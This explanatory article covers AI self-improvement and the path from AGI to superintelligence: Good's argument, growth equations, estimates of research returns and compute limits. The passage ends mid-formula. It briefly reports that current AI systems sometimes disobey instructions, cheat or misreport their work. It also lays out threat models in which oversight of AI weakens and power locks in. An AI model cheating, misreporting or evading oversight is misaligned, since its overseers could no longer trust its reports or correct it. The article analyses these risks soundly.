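# From artificial general intelligence to superintelligence: why the transition may decide how well life goes afterwards

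## What the transition is and why it might be decisive

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence (AI) that does roughly the full range of human cognitive work about as well as a capable person. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every cognitive field, and on some definitions more capable than large organisations of people. The transition is the period from the first AGI to the first superintelligence. Post-singularity welfare means how well life goes once superintelligence exists, for every being whose life can go well or badly. That includes people and many animals, and may eventually include some AI systems.

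Researchers expect so much of this period because AI research is itself cognitive work, so AI that is good at it can help to produce better AI, which can help more in turn. This feedback loop is called recursive self-improvement. A strong enough loop would bring an intelligence explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines this as an acceleration that packs years of AI progress into months or less. The paper's 22 authors include the machine-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and people from the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. They call the evidence preliminary but think such an explosion could be the most consequential technological development in history.

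Older writers call the same prospect "the singularity". In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) distinguished three uses of the term: a loose one, for technological change so fast that its consequences are unforeseeable; a strict one, for a point at which speed and intelligence become infinite; and an intermediate one, for an intelligence explosion caused by machines designing better machines, whether or not anything becomes infinite. "Post-singularity" has the intermediate sense here. The laws of physics presumably rule out the infinite version, and the questions about welfare don't depend on it. Chalmers thought the singularity could bring enormous benefits, including a cure for all known diseases and an end to poverty, but also enormous dangers, including the end of the human race.

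### Where the transition begins and ends

It would be convenient if the transition had a first day and a last day. It probably won't.

The transition begins at AGI, which *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) puts at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. Researchers at Google DeepMind published the report in June 2026 and have since revised it ("ASI" is their abbreviation for superintelligence). Their bar for AGI is somewhat lower than the "capable person" of the definition above, and nobody knows how long AI would take to get from one to the other. AI abilities also improve unevenly. A system can be superhuman at mathematics or at breaking into computers and still be poor at learning on the job, at very long tasks or at robust planning, all of which Genewein and colleagues list as practical limits of current models. They expect the first AGI to be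 superhuman at many things when it arrives, because it will count as general only once its weakest abilities have caught up.

AI in late 2026 is uneven in this way. According to Chan and colleagues, it now writes most of the code at the companies that build it, and the best systems complete research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from seconds in 2023. But the same systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat or misreport their work, and OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish.

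The unevenness matters because the feedback loop depends on skill at AI research, not on skill at everything. Chalmers noted that the loop could start with a system well below human level overall if it could improve itself, though he doubted that such systems were common. Chan and colleagues give reasons to expect something similar in practice. AI research is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success, and the companies doing it have a strong competitive motive to automate it and unmatched data on how their own staff work. AI could therefore be improving itself quickly before anyone agrees that AGI exists. The unevenness could also help, because if AI becomes superhuman at cyber work or mathematics long before it does so in general, society gets a warning and more time to respond.

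Superintelligence is hard to define by comparison with humans because people can do more as their tools improve. In the extreme case, they could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and giving it the task. Genewein and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting the humans in the comparison to the technology of 2010. Their superintelligence reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with that technology, and it does so in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, doesn't qualify however well it plays, because it plays only Go. AI at expert level in every field, but no higher, would fall between their AGI and their superintelligence, though they grant that one could arguably call it a form of superintelligence already.

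Chalmers instead defined superintelligence as intelligence at least as far above the cleverest human's as the cleverest human's is above a mouse's, and he did not count extra speed as extra intelligence. A million fast, well-organised copies of an ordinary AGI might outdo an entire research field without any one of them being cleverer than a clever person. Together they would pass the DeepMind test, though no single copy would pass Chalmers's. The DeepMind test looks more useful for judging the effect on everyone else's lives, because people would have to live with the output of the whole collective.

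### Good's argument and the premise it leaves out

The classic case for an intelligence explosion comes from the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper that other catalogues date to 1965, needed only a few lines for it:

1. An ultraintelligent machine, by definition, far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
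2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and so on.
5. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine is the last invention people will ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

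Steps 1 to 3 are hard to fault. Step 2 is true, and step 3 follows from the definition. The first improvement in step 4 is also fairly safe to assume, because a machine that designs better than the people who built it should be able to design something better than itself. But Good gave no reason to think that each improvement makes the next one at least as easy. Without that assumption, the improvements in step 4 can continue forever and still add up to very little.

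Chalmers named the missing assumption the proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He called it the most crucial assumption in the argument and gave an example of how it might fail. The first machine improves on its designer by 10 per cent, the next generation gains only 5 per cent, the one after that 2.5 per cent, and so on by halves. Even over infinitely many generations, the total improvement never gets past about 21 per cent. If each generation instead gains 10 per cent, then after 49 generations the machines are more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point, which is the sort of multiple that Chalmers suggested might count as superintelligence. Every machine in both series designs a better one, as Good said, but only the series with constant gains leads to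 an intelligence explosion.

The proportionality thesis could fail in other ways. Intelligence might have a ceiling, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers. The choice of scale also matters, because explosive growth on one scale of intelligence can look slow on a logarithmic one, so the argument needs a scale that fits what people ordinarily mean by "intelligence". Chalmers responded by weakening the thesis so that it only has to hold for one kind of system that people can build, over enough generations (he suggested a hundred) to get from slightly superhuman to far superhuman.

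In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) grants that machines may reach human-level intelligence and disputes only the assumption about how fast their intelligence would grow. Intelligence that grew by 2 per cent a year would need almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold, and even intelligence that doubled every two years would need twenty. An explosion therefore requires very fast or accelerating growth, sustained over several orders of magnitude. Thorstad thinks that defenders of the hypothesis need far stronger evidence for such growth than they have given, because in most fields good ideas get harder to find as research goes on.

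The best reply for Good's side, which he did not make, is that an improved AI can be faster or need less computing power as well as being a better designer, so the same computers can run more of it. Chan and colleagues make this central to their account, in which each advance enlarges the automated workforce looking for the next one. Even if ideas get harder to find, the workforce may grow fast enough to make up for it. Whether it does depends on a measurable quantity that determines what the growth equations predict, and analysing the word "ultraintelligent" cannot settle it.

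Good was more confident that an intelligence explosion would happen than about how it would affect people's lives. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that it might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. Good (1962) imagined medicine making giant strides every month, with overpopulation and unemployment as side effects. Chalmers later gave a reason why welfare after the singularity would not automatically rise with intelligence. An explosion in one capacity produces an explosion in another only if the two are correlated, and he found a correlation with intelligence easier to believe for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy.

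### Four routes to superintelligence

AGI could lead to superintelligence in ways other than Good's loop. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes, which can run at the same time and speed one another up.

The most familiar route is scaling, which means using larger models, more data and more compute (the hardware and computing operations that developers use to train and run AI and to test research ideas). It is the only route with a historical record to extrapolate from. One argument for scaling treats intelligence as search, through possible explanations when a system learns and through possible futures when it plans, so that more compute allows more search. But brute-force search fails in nearly every serious domain, including chess, where strong programs rely on directing the search towards promising moves. Nobody knows how far additional scale would keep producing general ability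 before the returns shrink.

The second possibility is a new paradigm. The current approach is to train a very large neural network to predict human-made text and other data, refine it in several further stages, and then freeze it. Researchers are extending this approach, for instance with systems that keep learning after release. A new paradigm would be a more drastic change, such as brain-like hardware or a training process built on trial and error from the start. Genewein and colleagues think such shifts are nearly impossible to forecast, but they don't see that as a reason to dismiss them.

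Superintelligence might also come from collectives of agents. A research institute solves problems that no member could solve alone, and a company or market made up of AGIs might do the same on a larger scale. Its members could share knowledge at very high bandwidth, and an AGI chief executive could talk to every employee, which would remove much of the need for layers of management. But human groups gain much from the diversity of their members, and it is an open question whether near-identical copies can gain from diversity and specialisation in the same way. Most of the benefit from today's AI groups comes from working in parallel rather than from real specialisation.

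The remaining route is recursive improvement, which Genewein and colleagues break down into three mechanisms. First, AI can write better code and designs for its successors. Second, it can produce data and tools that its successors learn from. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman chess this way, with its basic design unchanged, by searching for good moves and then training on the results. Third, AI systems can divide up labour, which frees resources for more systems and finer specialisation. This route has no historical precedent on which to base a forecast. Improvement could accelerate dramatically, stall or do something in between.

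If the proportionality thesis is false, recursive improvement stalls, but the other three routes remain open, so a critic of Good has to address those too. They are probably slower, because scaling and large collectives need money, electricity and chips. Genewein and colleagues describe frictions on every route.

### Ten times a year

How much would the computing side grow if current trends simply went on? The usual measure is effective compute, which is hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the software running on it. Genewein and colleagues build their estimate from three yearly factors:

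- Better hardware gives about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar.
- Investment in hardware grows about 2.5 times.
- Better algorithms do the same job with about a third of the compute, which is a factor of 3.

The factors multiply because each acts on the result of the others. If developers spend 2.5 times as much money and each dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute, they can run 3.75 times as many operations. If each operation also achieves three times as much, effective compute grows by a factor of 2.5 × 1.5 × 3 = 11.25. The report conservatively rounds this down to 10.

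Growing tenfold every year for ten years means growing by a factor of ten billion. Genewein and colleagues suppose that the underlying model stops improving once it reaches AGI, and that there is initially enough compute for only 1,000 copies. After a year there could be 10,000 copies. After five years there could be 100 million, or one million running a hundred times faster. Extending the same calculation to ten years gives ten trillion copies, more than a thousand for each person alive. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether five years of this growth would produce superintelligence and, if not, whether ten or fifteen would.

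They warn that each factor in the estimate is uncertain, the hardware trend perhaps least, and that the uncertainties compound along with the growth. A newer estimate they cite, by Ho and colleagues, puts the algorithmic factor at 6 instead of 3, which would raise the overall estimate. Investment might also stop growing, which would lower it.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
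|---|---|---|
| Three factors, unrounded | 11.25 | about 32 billion |
| Rounded down | 10 | 10 billion |
| Algorithms improve 6 times a year | 22.5 | about 33 trillion |
| Investment stays flat | 4.5 | about 3.4 million |

The highest and lowest rows differ by a factor of nearly ten million. The investment factor is the least likely to last a decade, because 2.5-fold annual growth for ten years means spending about 9,500 times as much as today. Chan and colleagues report that AI companies already deploy more capital, as a share of the American economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. There is therefore no room for such a rise unless the economy itself grows explosively. Genewein and colleagues think software gains may be enough to keep effective compute growing exponentially for another decade even if investment or hardware slows. The multiplier would be smaller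 in that case.

A second uncertainty is how much more capable AI would become with ten billion times the effective compute. If each new capability requires exponentially more compute than the last, exponential growth in compute yields only steady progress. If capabilities instead grow in proportion to compute, they grow exponentially too. Genewein and colleagues say that a definitive answer is impossible.

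### The thesis in four premises

None of this yet shows that the transition would decide how well life goes afterwards. For that, the argument needs four premises:

1. **The transition is fast.** AI speeds up its own development so much that laws, institutions and safety research cannot keep pace.
2. **Oversight weakens.** As people do less of the research, they lose both the occasions and the expertise to find faults in it, and nobody yet knows how to make AI a reliable supervisor of other AI.
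3. **Checks on power weaken.** Rival states, companies and branches of government restrain one another only while none of them can vastly out-think and out-execute the rest.
4. **The results last.** Whatever the transition settles, such as who rules or which values guide society, becomes very hard to change for a very long time, a condition known as lock-in.

The welfare of those who live after the transition therefore depends heavily on how it goes, for better or worse. A transition that went well could bring medical cures forward by years or decades, and it would then be good for the results to last.

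The first three premises follow the three dangers described by Chan and colleagues, who also offer counterpoints. Even superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much, because running experiments and setting up supply chains takes time. AI could accelerate safety research along with everything else. And if the technology spreads widely and quickly enough, checks on power may survive.

If one of the premises is false, the damage to the thesis depends heavily on which one. If the results do not last, the transition might still be as terrible as a world war or as wonderful as the end of one, but later generations could undo what they disliked, so it would not be decisive in the sense used here. Extinction is the exception, because it is permanent in itself. If oversight holds, AI does what its operators want, and the outcome depends on who they are, so weakened checks on power could still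 let a few people control the future. If checks on power hold but oversight fails, many rival groups each run AI that none of them can supervise, and the balance of power among them gives little protection against the AI itself. The thesis can therefore survive if only one of premises 2 and 3 is false. It is in serious difficulty if both are, because a world with working oversight and working checks can presumably correct most of its mistakes.

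This makes the thesis more likely to be true than if it needed all four premises. Suppose premises 2, 3 and 4 are independent and each has a 50% chance of being true. If the thesis needed all three, its chance would be one in eight. If it needs premise 4 and at least one of the other two, its chance is three in eight. The premises are surely not independent, and the 50% figures are only illustrative.

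Premise 1 concerns speed, which makes the other failures more likely because it gives people less time to notice and respond to a fault in their AI or a rival's growing lead. But the other three premises do not mention a rate, and a slow transition could still be decisive. Chan and colleagues point out that in the longer run, automating key state functions could reduce the human cooperation that anyone needs to seize or consolidate power. For example, a state might hand its tax collection, its policing and finally its army to AI over thirty years. Each step might look sensible at the time, but by the end the rulers would need the consent of far fewer people than any rulers before them. People would have many more chances to object over thirty years than over thirty weeks, so a slow transition would settle the future only if they let most of those chances pass.

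## When AI that improves AI speeds up, and when it slows down

Good's argument holds only if each improvement in AI makes the next one at least as easy. Economists have long asked whether this is true of technology in general, and most recent models of recursive self-improvement use an equation that the economist Charles I. Jones published in 1995. Researchers apply this equation to a software intelligence explosion, which would come from better algorithms, data and code alone, with the stock of hardware fixed. Chan and colleagues focus on software because a developer can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately, whereas better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

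### Jones's equation

The equation gives the speed at which technology improves:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology. In the AI version it usually means software efficiency, so A doubles when the same hardware can do twice as much AI work. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the rate at which A rises. L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant for each researcher's productivity.

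The exponent λ (lambda) allows for crowding, which economists call the stepping-on-toes effect. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. Jones assumed that λ is at most 1, because people working on the same problems at the same time duplicate some of one another's results and spend time coordinating. At λ = 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast.

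The exponent β (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find, which economists call the fishing-out effect. It is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the left-hand side into a growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

If the workforce stays the same and β is 0.5, the growth rate falls by 29 per cent every time A doubles. AI research has already made some of its easy gains, and it can't make them again. Tadepalli (2026) gives two examples in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

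With a constant number of researchers, technology therefore keeps improving, but by a smaller percentage each year. Historically, however, the population has grown. Better technology fed more people, and more people had more ideas, which in Jones's account is why technology grew exponentially.

### What changes when the researchers are software

Suppose that AI does all the research. The amount of research labour is then the amount of hardware running AI researchers, C, multiplied by the efficiency of their software:

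L = C × A

Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many researchers on the same chips. Putting C × A in place of L gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

or, as a growth rate,

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

Neither δ nor C changes, so whether progress speeds up or slows down depends only on λ and β. When A doubles, the workforce doubles too, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. But the remaining ideas are harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Progress therefore accelerates if λ is above β and slows down if λ is below β, although it never stops in this model. (Chalmers's halving gains, by contrast, had a ceiling on their total.) The condition that λ exceeds β is a version of the proportionality thesis that researchers can try to measure.

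The step from A to L is safest when A measures inference efficiency, meaning how little compute a finished model needs to do a given amount of work. If inference efficiency doubles, the same compute can run twice as many copies. But most data on software progress concern training efficiency, meaning how little compute it takes to train a model to a given level. Better training efficiency can produce a more capable model instead of more copies of the old one, and Chan and colleagues concede that it is questionable to assume the effective workforce rises in proportion.

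### Two quantities called r

Papers on this subject often use a number called r, whose critical value is 1, but different papers use the letter for different quantities.

Chan and colleagues define the returns to research effort, r, as λ/β. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Adding up Jones's equation over time shows that A^β grows in proportion to the accumulated total of L^λ. If research effort has been growing at a steady rate, that total grows in proportion to L^λ, so A grows in proportion to L^(λ/β), and one doubling of research produces λ/β doublings of efficiency. Once the researchers are software, one doubling of efficiency is enough to double the research workforce. If r is above 1, each doubling of research therefore raises efficiency by more than is needed to double research again.

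*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) instead uses r for the whole exponent on A, 1+λ−β. Both versions of r are above 1 when λ exceeds β, equal to 1 when λ equals β, and below 1 when λ is smaller, so confusing them doesn't affect predictions of whether doublings get faster or slower, but it can badly distort forecasts of how quickly efficiency grows. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the ratio λ/β is 1.5 and the exponent is 1.2. If the first doubling takes four months, using 1.5 as the exponent would imply that efficiency becomes infinite about 14 months after the start of that doubling, when the correct figure is about 31. From here on, r means λ/β.

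### Two worked cases

The numbers in these cases are only illustrative. In both, the first doubling of efficiency takes four months.

**When λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4**, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(0.6 − 0.4), or about 1.15, so each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the last. The doublings take 4 months, 3.5 months, 3.0 months and so on, and the infinite series adds up to 4 ÷ (1 − 0.87), or about 31 months with unrounded figures. The curve has a vertical asymptote at that point, meaning that A grows without limit as the time approaches 31 months, which is a singularity in the strict mathematical sense.

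When **λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5**, λ − β is −0.1, and each doubling takes 1.07 times as long as the last. Efficiency has no asymptote and grows more slowly than any exponential, though still fast by ordinary standards.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = β | λ = 0.4, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r (λ/β) | 1.5 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Exponent (1+λ−β) | 1.2 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Length of each doubling, relative to the last | 0.87 | 1 | 1.07 |
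| Time to a thousandfold gain | 23 months | 40 months | 56 months |
| Time to a millionfold gain | 29 months | 80 months | 167 months |
| Time to an infinite gain | 31 months | never | never |

The outer columns differ less at first than the words "explosion" and "fizzle" suggest. When r is below 1, the first thousandfold gain takes a bit more than twice as long as when r is above 1, but the second takes more than nine years instead of six months.

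Accelerating growth could describe AI progress well over many orders of magnitude before some limit takes over, just as exponential growth often describes the early part of a process that later levels off, such as the growth of an animal population. This doesn't require believing that progress would ever become infinite, and Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes that. Chan and colleagues likewise say that r must eventually fall below 1, because computing has physical limits.

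### What r might be

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made an influential case for a high value in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They argued from the available evidence that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. Chan and colleagues take their estimates from Ho and Whitfill's *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), a post for the research organisation Epoch AI. As the title suggests, Ho and Whitfill are less confident in these estimates than some of their readers are.

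To measure research input, they counted published papers on computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models in OpenAlex, an index of scholarly work. To measure research output, they used earlier estimates of how fast better software had reduced the compute needed for a given result.

The earlier estimates gave only one average growth rate per subfield rather than yearly data, so Ho and Whitfill used Bayesian inference. They started with a wide range of possible values for the exponents, chosen so that exponential growth was the typical outcome, and then gave more weight to the values that best fitted the data.

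The central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9. The highest is for language models, with a 90 per cent credible interval (the range that contains r with 90 per cent probability, if the statistical model is right) of about 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two subfields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, and both include values at which progress slows down. The value of r is therefore much less certain than it appears from the central estimates alone.

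The credible intervals also don't account for the possibility that the data measure the wrong thing. Research in one subfield often helps another. For example, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, relies on a technique that owes much to computer vision research, which a count of language papers misses. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so a broader measure of input might show that effort grew more slowly for the same progress, which would make the true r higher.

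Other errors have the opposite effect. Hardware grew rapidly during the years that the data cover, and some software improvements help mainly at large scale. According to Chan and colleagues, some of the gains attributed to software may therefore have depended on more hardware, and r would be lower if hardware stopped growing. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, such as better tools for it to use, and including these could raise r.

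Ho and Whitfill also measured input by the growth of staff and compute at OpenAI between 2022 and 2025. They put the continuous annual growth rate at about 0.85 for staff and 1.3 for compute. Because OpenAI spends much more of its research money on compute than on people, they gave compute about two-thirds of the weight, so total input grew at about 1.15 a year. Software efficiency grew at about 1.1, which makes the ratio of software growth to input growth 0.96, just below the threshold of 1. This ratio counts the growth of both staff and compute. If hardware were fixed and only the AI workforce grew, Ho and Whitfill would divide all their estimates by three, including those from paper counts, which would put every estimate below 1. Whether that adjustment is right depends on how far extra researchers can make up for a lack of compute for experiments.

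Tadepalli, working mostly from other people's estimates of software progress, gets a central estimate of 1.07, very close to the threshold of 1, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The model also requires AI to take over new research tasks fast enough. The evidence does not settle whether the true value is above or below 1. It gives some reason to take a software intelligence explosion seriously, but it is too weak to justify planning on the assumption that one will or won't happen.

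### The tenfold calculation

Chan and colleagues calculate from Ho and Whitfill's central estimates that the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half if AI research were fully automated, r stayed at its current value and nothing else slowed progress. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

The calculation is the first worked case with different numbers:

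1. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, a difference of 0.39.
2. Each doubling of software efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the last.
3. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, efficiency has to double about 8.5 times, which is a gain of roughly 360-fold.
4. Training efficiency currently doubles about every 4.5 months from software improvements alone, and Chan and colleagues use this as the length of the first doubling.
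5. They round up to nine doublings, which take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76), or about 17 months.

The arithmetic is right, but it uses λ = 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Ho and Whitfill call this unrealistic. Their data cannot determine the two exponents separately, and they hope that the ratio, r, is more reliable. But the tenfold calculation uses the difference between the exponents, not the ratio. If r stays the same and λ drops to 1, the highest value that Jones allowed, the difference shrinks to 0.28 and the tenfold point arrives after about 23 months. With the same r and λ at 0.6, it takes about 37 months, more than twice as long as the published figure.

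The tenfold point is also close to the singularity, where efficiency in the model becomes infinite. In this type of model, growth always becomes ten times as fast when nine-tenths of the time to the singularity has passed. With Chan and colleagues' numbers, the singularity comes at about 19 months, only two months after the tenfold point. So the calculation relies on the equation quite near the point where everyone expects it to fail.

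All of this assumes full automation, which has not happened. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models the current feedback loop as a chain of elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 per cent change in another. Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in AI raises research output by 0.5 per cent, and 1 per cent more research output speeds up progress by 0.6 per cent. The strength of the loop is the product of the two, 0.3, so one low elasticity weakens the whole loop. By the paper's rough calculation, today's loops are too weak to sustain an acceleration without more people or hardware, but they seem to be getting stronger. In a note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who both worked on the paper, write that the least certain link in the chain is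 how much improvements in AI speed up the discovery of better algorithms. They cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Such an acceleration might be hard to see coming. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the loop with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for diseases, which compares how strong the feedback is with how quickly further progress gets harder. Above 1, small improvements build on one another from one development cycle to the next. AI development could cross that threshold before anyone noticed progress getting faster. Progress can also be very fast below the threshold, for instance when companies spend much more on hardware, so a run of impressive new models isn't enough to show that AI development has crossed it.

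### How long it takes to go around the loop

In the models so far, every improvement in AI speeds up research immediately. Real improvements have to wait for a person or an AI system to design an experiment, run it, and train or modify a model. Ord calls the length of this cycle the "generation time" and shows that a singularity depends on it more than on anything else.

If each loop of AI improving AI takes a fixed amount of time, however short, only finitely many loops can finish by any given date. Each loop adds a finite amount to a capability level that started out finite, so the level is still finite on that date. Even if capability grew faster than any exponential, its curve would never have a vertical asymptote.

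A singularity becomes possible only if the loops get shorter. Ord's singularity theorem gives the exact requirement, which consists of two conditions:

- **The Zeno condition.** The generation times must shrink so fast that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period. The name refers to the ancient philosopher Zeno, whose paradoxes involve completing infinitely many steps.
- **The boundlessness condition.** The improvements must add up to infinity, not to some finite limit.

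Both conditions are necessary for a singularity, and together they are sufficient. Chalmers's halving gains fail the boundlessness condition, so they could not produce a singularity even if all the loops took place in one afternoon. Loops that take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on fail the Zeno condition. They shrink towards zero, but their total time grows without limit, so no amount of improvement per loop can produce a singularity. If the loops shorten fast enough, adding the same small improvement each time is sufficient.

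An example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave in 1985 meets both conditions. He supposed that computer speeds double every two years and that AI takes over the research that produces these doublings. After the first doubling, the AI researchers run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that takes half a year. Since 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4, computing speed would become infinite after four years. But as Ord points out, real chips have needed more and more labour and money for each doubling, and a new generation of chips takes time to make however fast its designers think.

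Software loops are faster, but they probably have a minimum length too. Training a leading model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. An AI system could take only seconds to rewrite the program that gives it instructions and tools, but Ord expects that such a loop would soon run out of useful changes if the model inside it stayed the same.

The first worked case, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, shows the effect of a minimum. Suppose research starts at the same pace as before, but improvements take effect only at the end of each three-month loop. Until then, the old generation keeps working at its old speed.

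| Time since the start | Gain if improvements take effect at once | Gain with a three-month loop |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 12-fold | 6-fold |
| 24 months | 1,800-fold | 63-fold |
| 30 months | 48 million-fold | 310-fold |
| 36 months | (past the singularity) | 2,200-fold |
| 48 months | (past the singularity) | 810,000-fold |

With this change, the singularity at 31 months disappears, but growth in efficiency still accelerates, from a rise of about half in the first loop to a factor of more than six in the sixteenth. The same change to Chan and colleagues' calculation would move the tenfold point from 17 months to about 27.

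Growth can therefore be faster than exponential without heading for a singularity. This is impossible in the usual power-law version of the model, but Ord thinks it is the more likely outcome. In the scenario he finds plausible, AI first speeds up the loop from human speeds towards machine speeds, and progress accelerates. When the loop can't get any faster, progress settles into steady but very fast exponential growth. Later it levels off as the remaining improvements run out.

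This makes measurements harder to interpret. Suppose that some index of AI ability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. Growth could follow that pattern forever without reaching a singularity, even though it might look like the beginning of one. No measurement over a limited period can prove that a singularity is coming or rule one out, because that depends on how the curve continues. Ord still counts an exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and would also consider how quickly and how far developers can shorten the loop.

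### More efficient is not the same as more intelligent

In nearly all of these models, A measures efficiency. As it rises, the same hardware can run more AI researchers, but they are no cleverer than before. Ord says the models describe an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, and that there is still no proper model of an intelligence explosion.

Ord nevertheless regards the models as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers that can improve their own efficiency can also work on their own intelligence, and would presumably do whichever helped more. That seems right as long as the AI is good enough to do the research, but if it isn't, extra copies may be of little use. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world. Tadepalli objects that the standard model implies that enough first-year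 computer-science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Including intelligence in the equation could raise or lower r. A researcher who is twice as intelligent may accomplish far more than two ordinary ones, which would raise r. But intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency for the same research effort, which would lower it. The choice of scale matters here too. Chess programs improve roughly linearly on the Elo scale but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent, and both descriptions are correct.

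Some measures can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. As a system approaches 100 per cent reliability on one kind of task, the average time between its mistakes goes to infinity, but it might still be poor at other tasks. Efficiency might behave similarly. Even with unlimited computing power, AI could remain mediocre at tasks where there is no clear way to score its answers and train on the scores. An efficiency explosion would therefore not necessarily lead all the way to superintelligence.

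### The jump at full automation

After AI takes over the research, r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down. Whatever r is, progress could already be much faster at the moment AI takes over the research than it is today.

Chan and colleagues estimate how many automated researchers a single company could run. OpenAI has enough hardware to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (a token is a word or part of a word). On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run 20 million automated researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by up to a factor of ten either way. The leading companies now employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's systems.

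In Jones's equation, a thousandfold larger workforce multiplies the pace of progress by 1,000^λ. In the second worked case, where λ is 0.4 and r is 0.8, this makes progress about 16 times faster. The first doubling of efficiency takes about a week instead of four months, and the first thousandfold gain takes three and a half months instead of 56. Progress starts very fast but then slows because r is below 1.

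A factor of 16 is probably too high. Researchers have tested the equation on workforces that grow by a few per cent a year, not on one that grows a thousandfold, and it has no limit on how much work can go on in parallel. As Ho and Whitfill put it, even infinitely many Alec Radfords could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for their experiments to finish. The hardware available for those experiments would not have grown at all. Automation will also presumably come in stages, so some of the jump would arrive before the last human researcher stopped being needed. (Chan and colleagues leave the jump out of their tenfold calculation, which starts at today's pace, so on this point the calculation is cautious.)

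Suppose the pace rises only fivefold. With r at 0.8, the first thousandfold gain in software efficiency takes about 11 months. The pace falls by about 7 per cent with each doubling and returns to its pre-automation level after three years and nine months. By then software is about ten million times as efficient, unless it reaches a ceiling first. An economist would accurately say that the feedback loop had fizzled out, but a government or a safety team would have faced most of the difficulty in the first year.

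Ord similarly thinks that a tenfold speed-up in AI research would bring many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion, even if the research followed the same course it would have with human researchers. Progress would not accelerate after the initial jump or reach a singularity, but each year would still bring a decade's worth of advances.

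## What could hold the transition back

Jones's equation treats research labour as the only input that has to grow. AI research also needs computing time for experiments, months to train models, data, and people to do whatever AI can't. If any of these stays scarce, a workforce a thousand times larger could spend much of its time waiting.

Researchers who think a software intelligence explosion is plausible also take seriously the possibility that a shortage of compute could prevent one. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) lists this among the strongest objections to the idea.

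### Compute for experiments

Researchers need chips to test their ideas for training better models. How far a fixed stock of chips would limit a growing AI workforce depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a company trying to keep costs down will use σ per cent more compute per worker.

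When σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, so more thinking can make up for fewer experiments, for instance because researchers design them better or run only the promising ones. When σ is below 1, labour and compute are complements, and extra thinking soon adds very little. At σ = 0, they are useful only in fixed proportions, like cars and steering wheels.

The usual formula for combining compute (K) and labour (L) into total research effort (F), with equal weights, is

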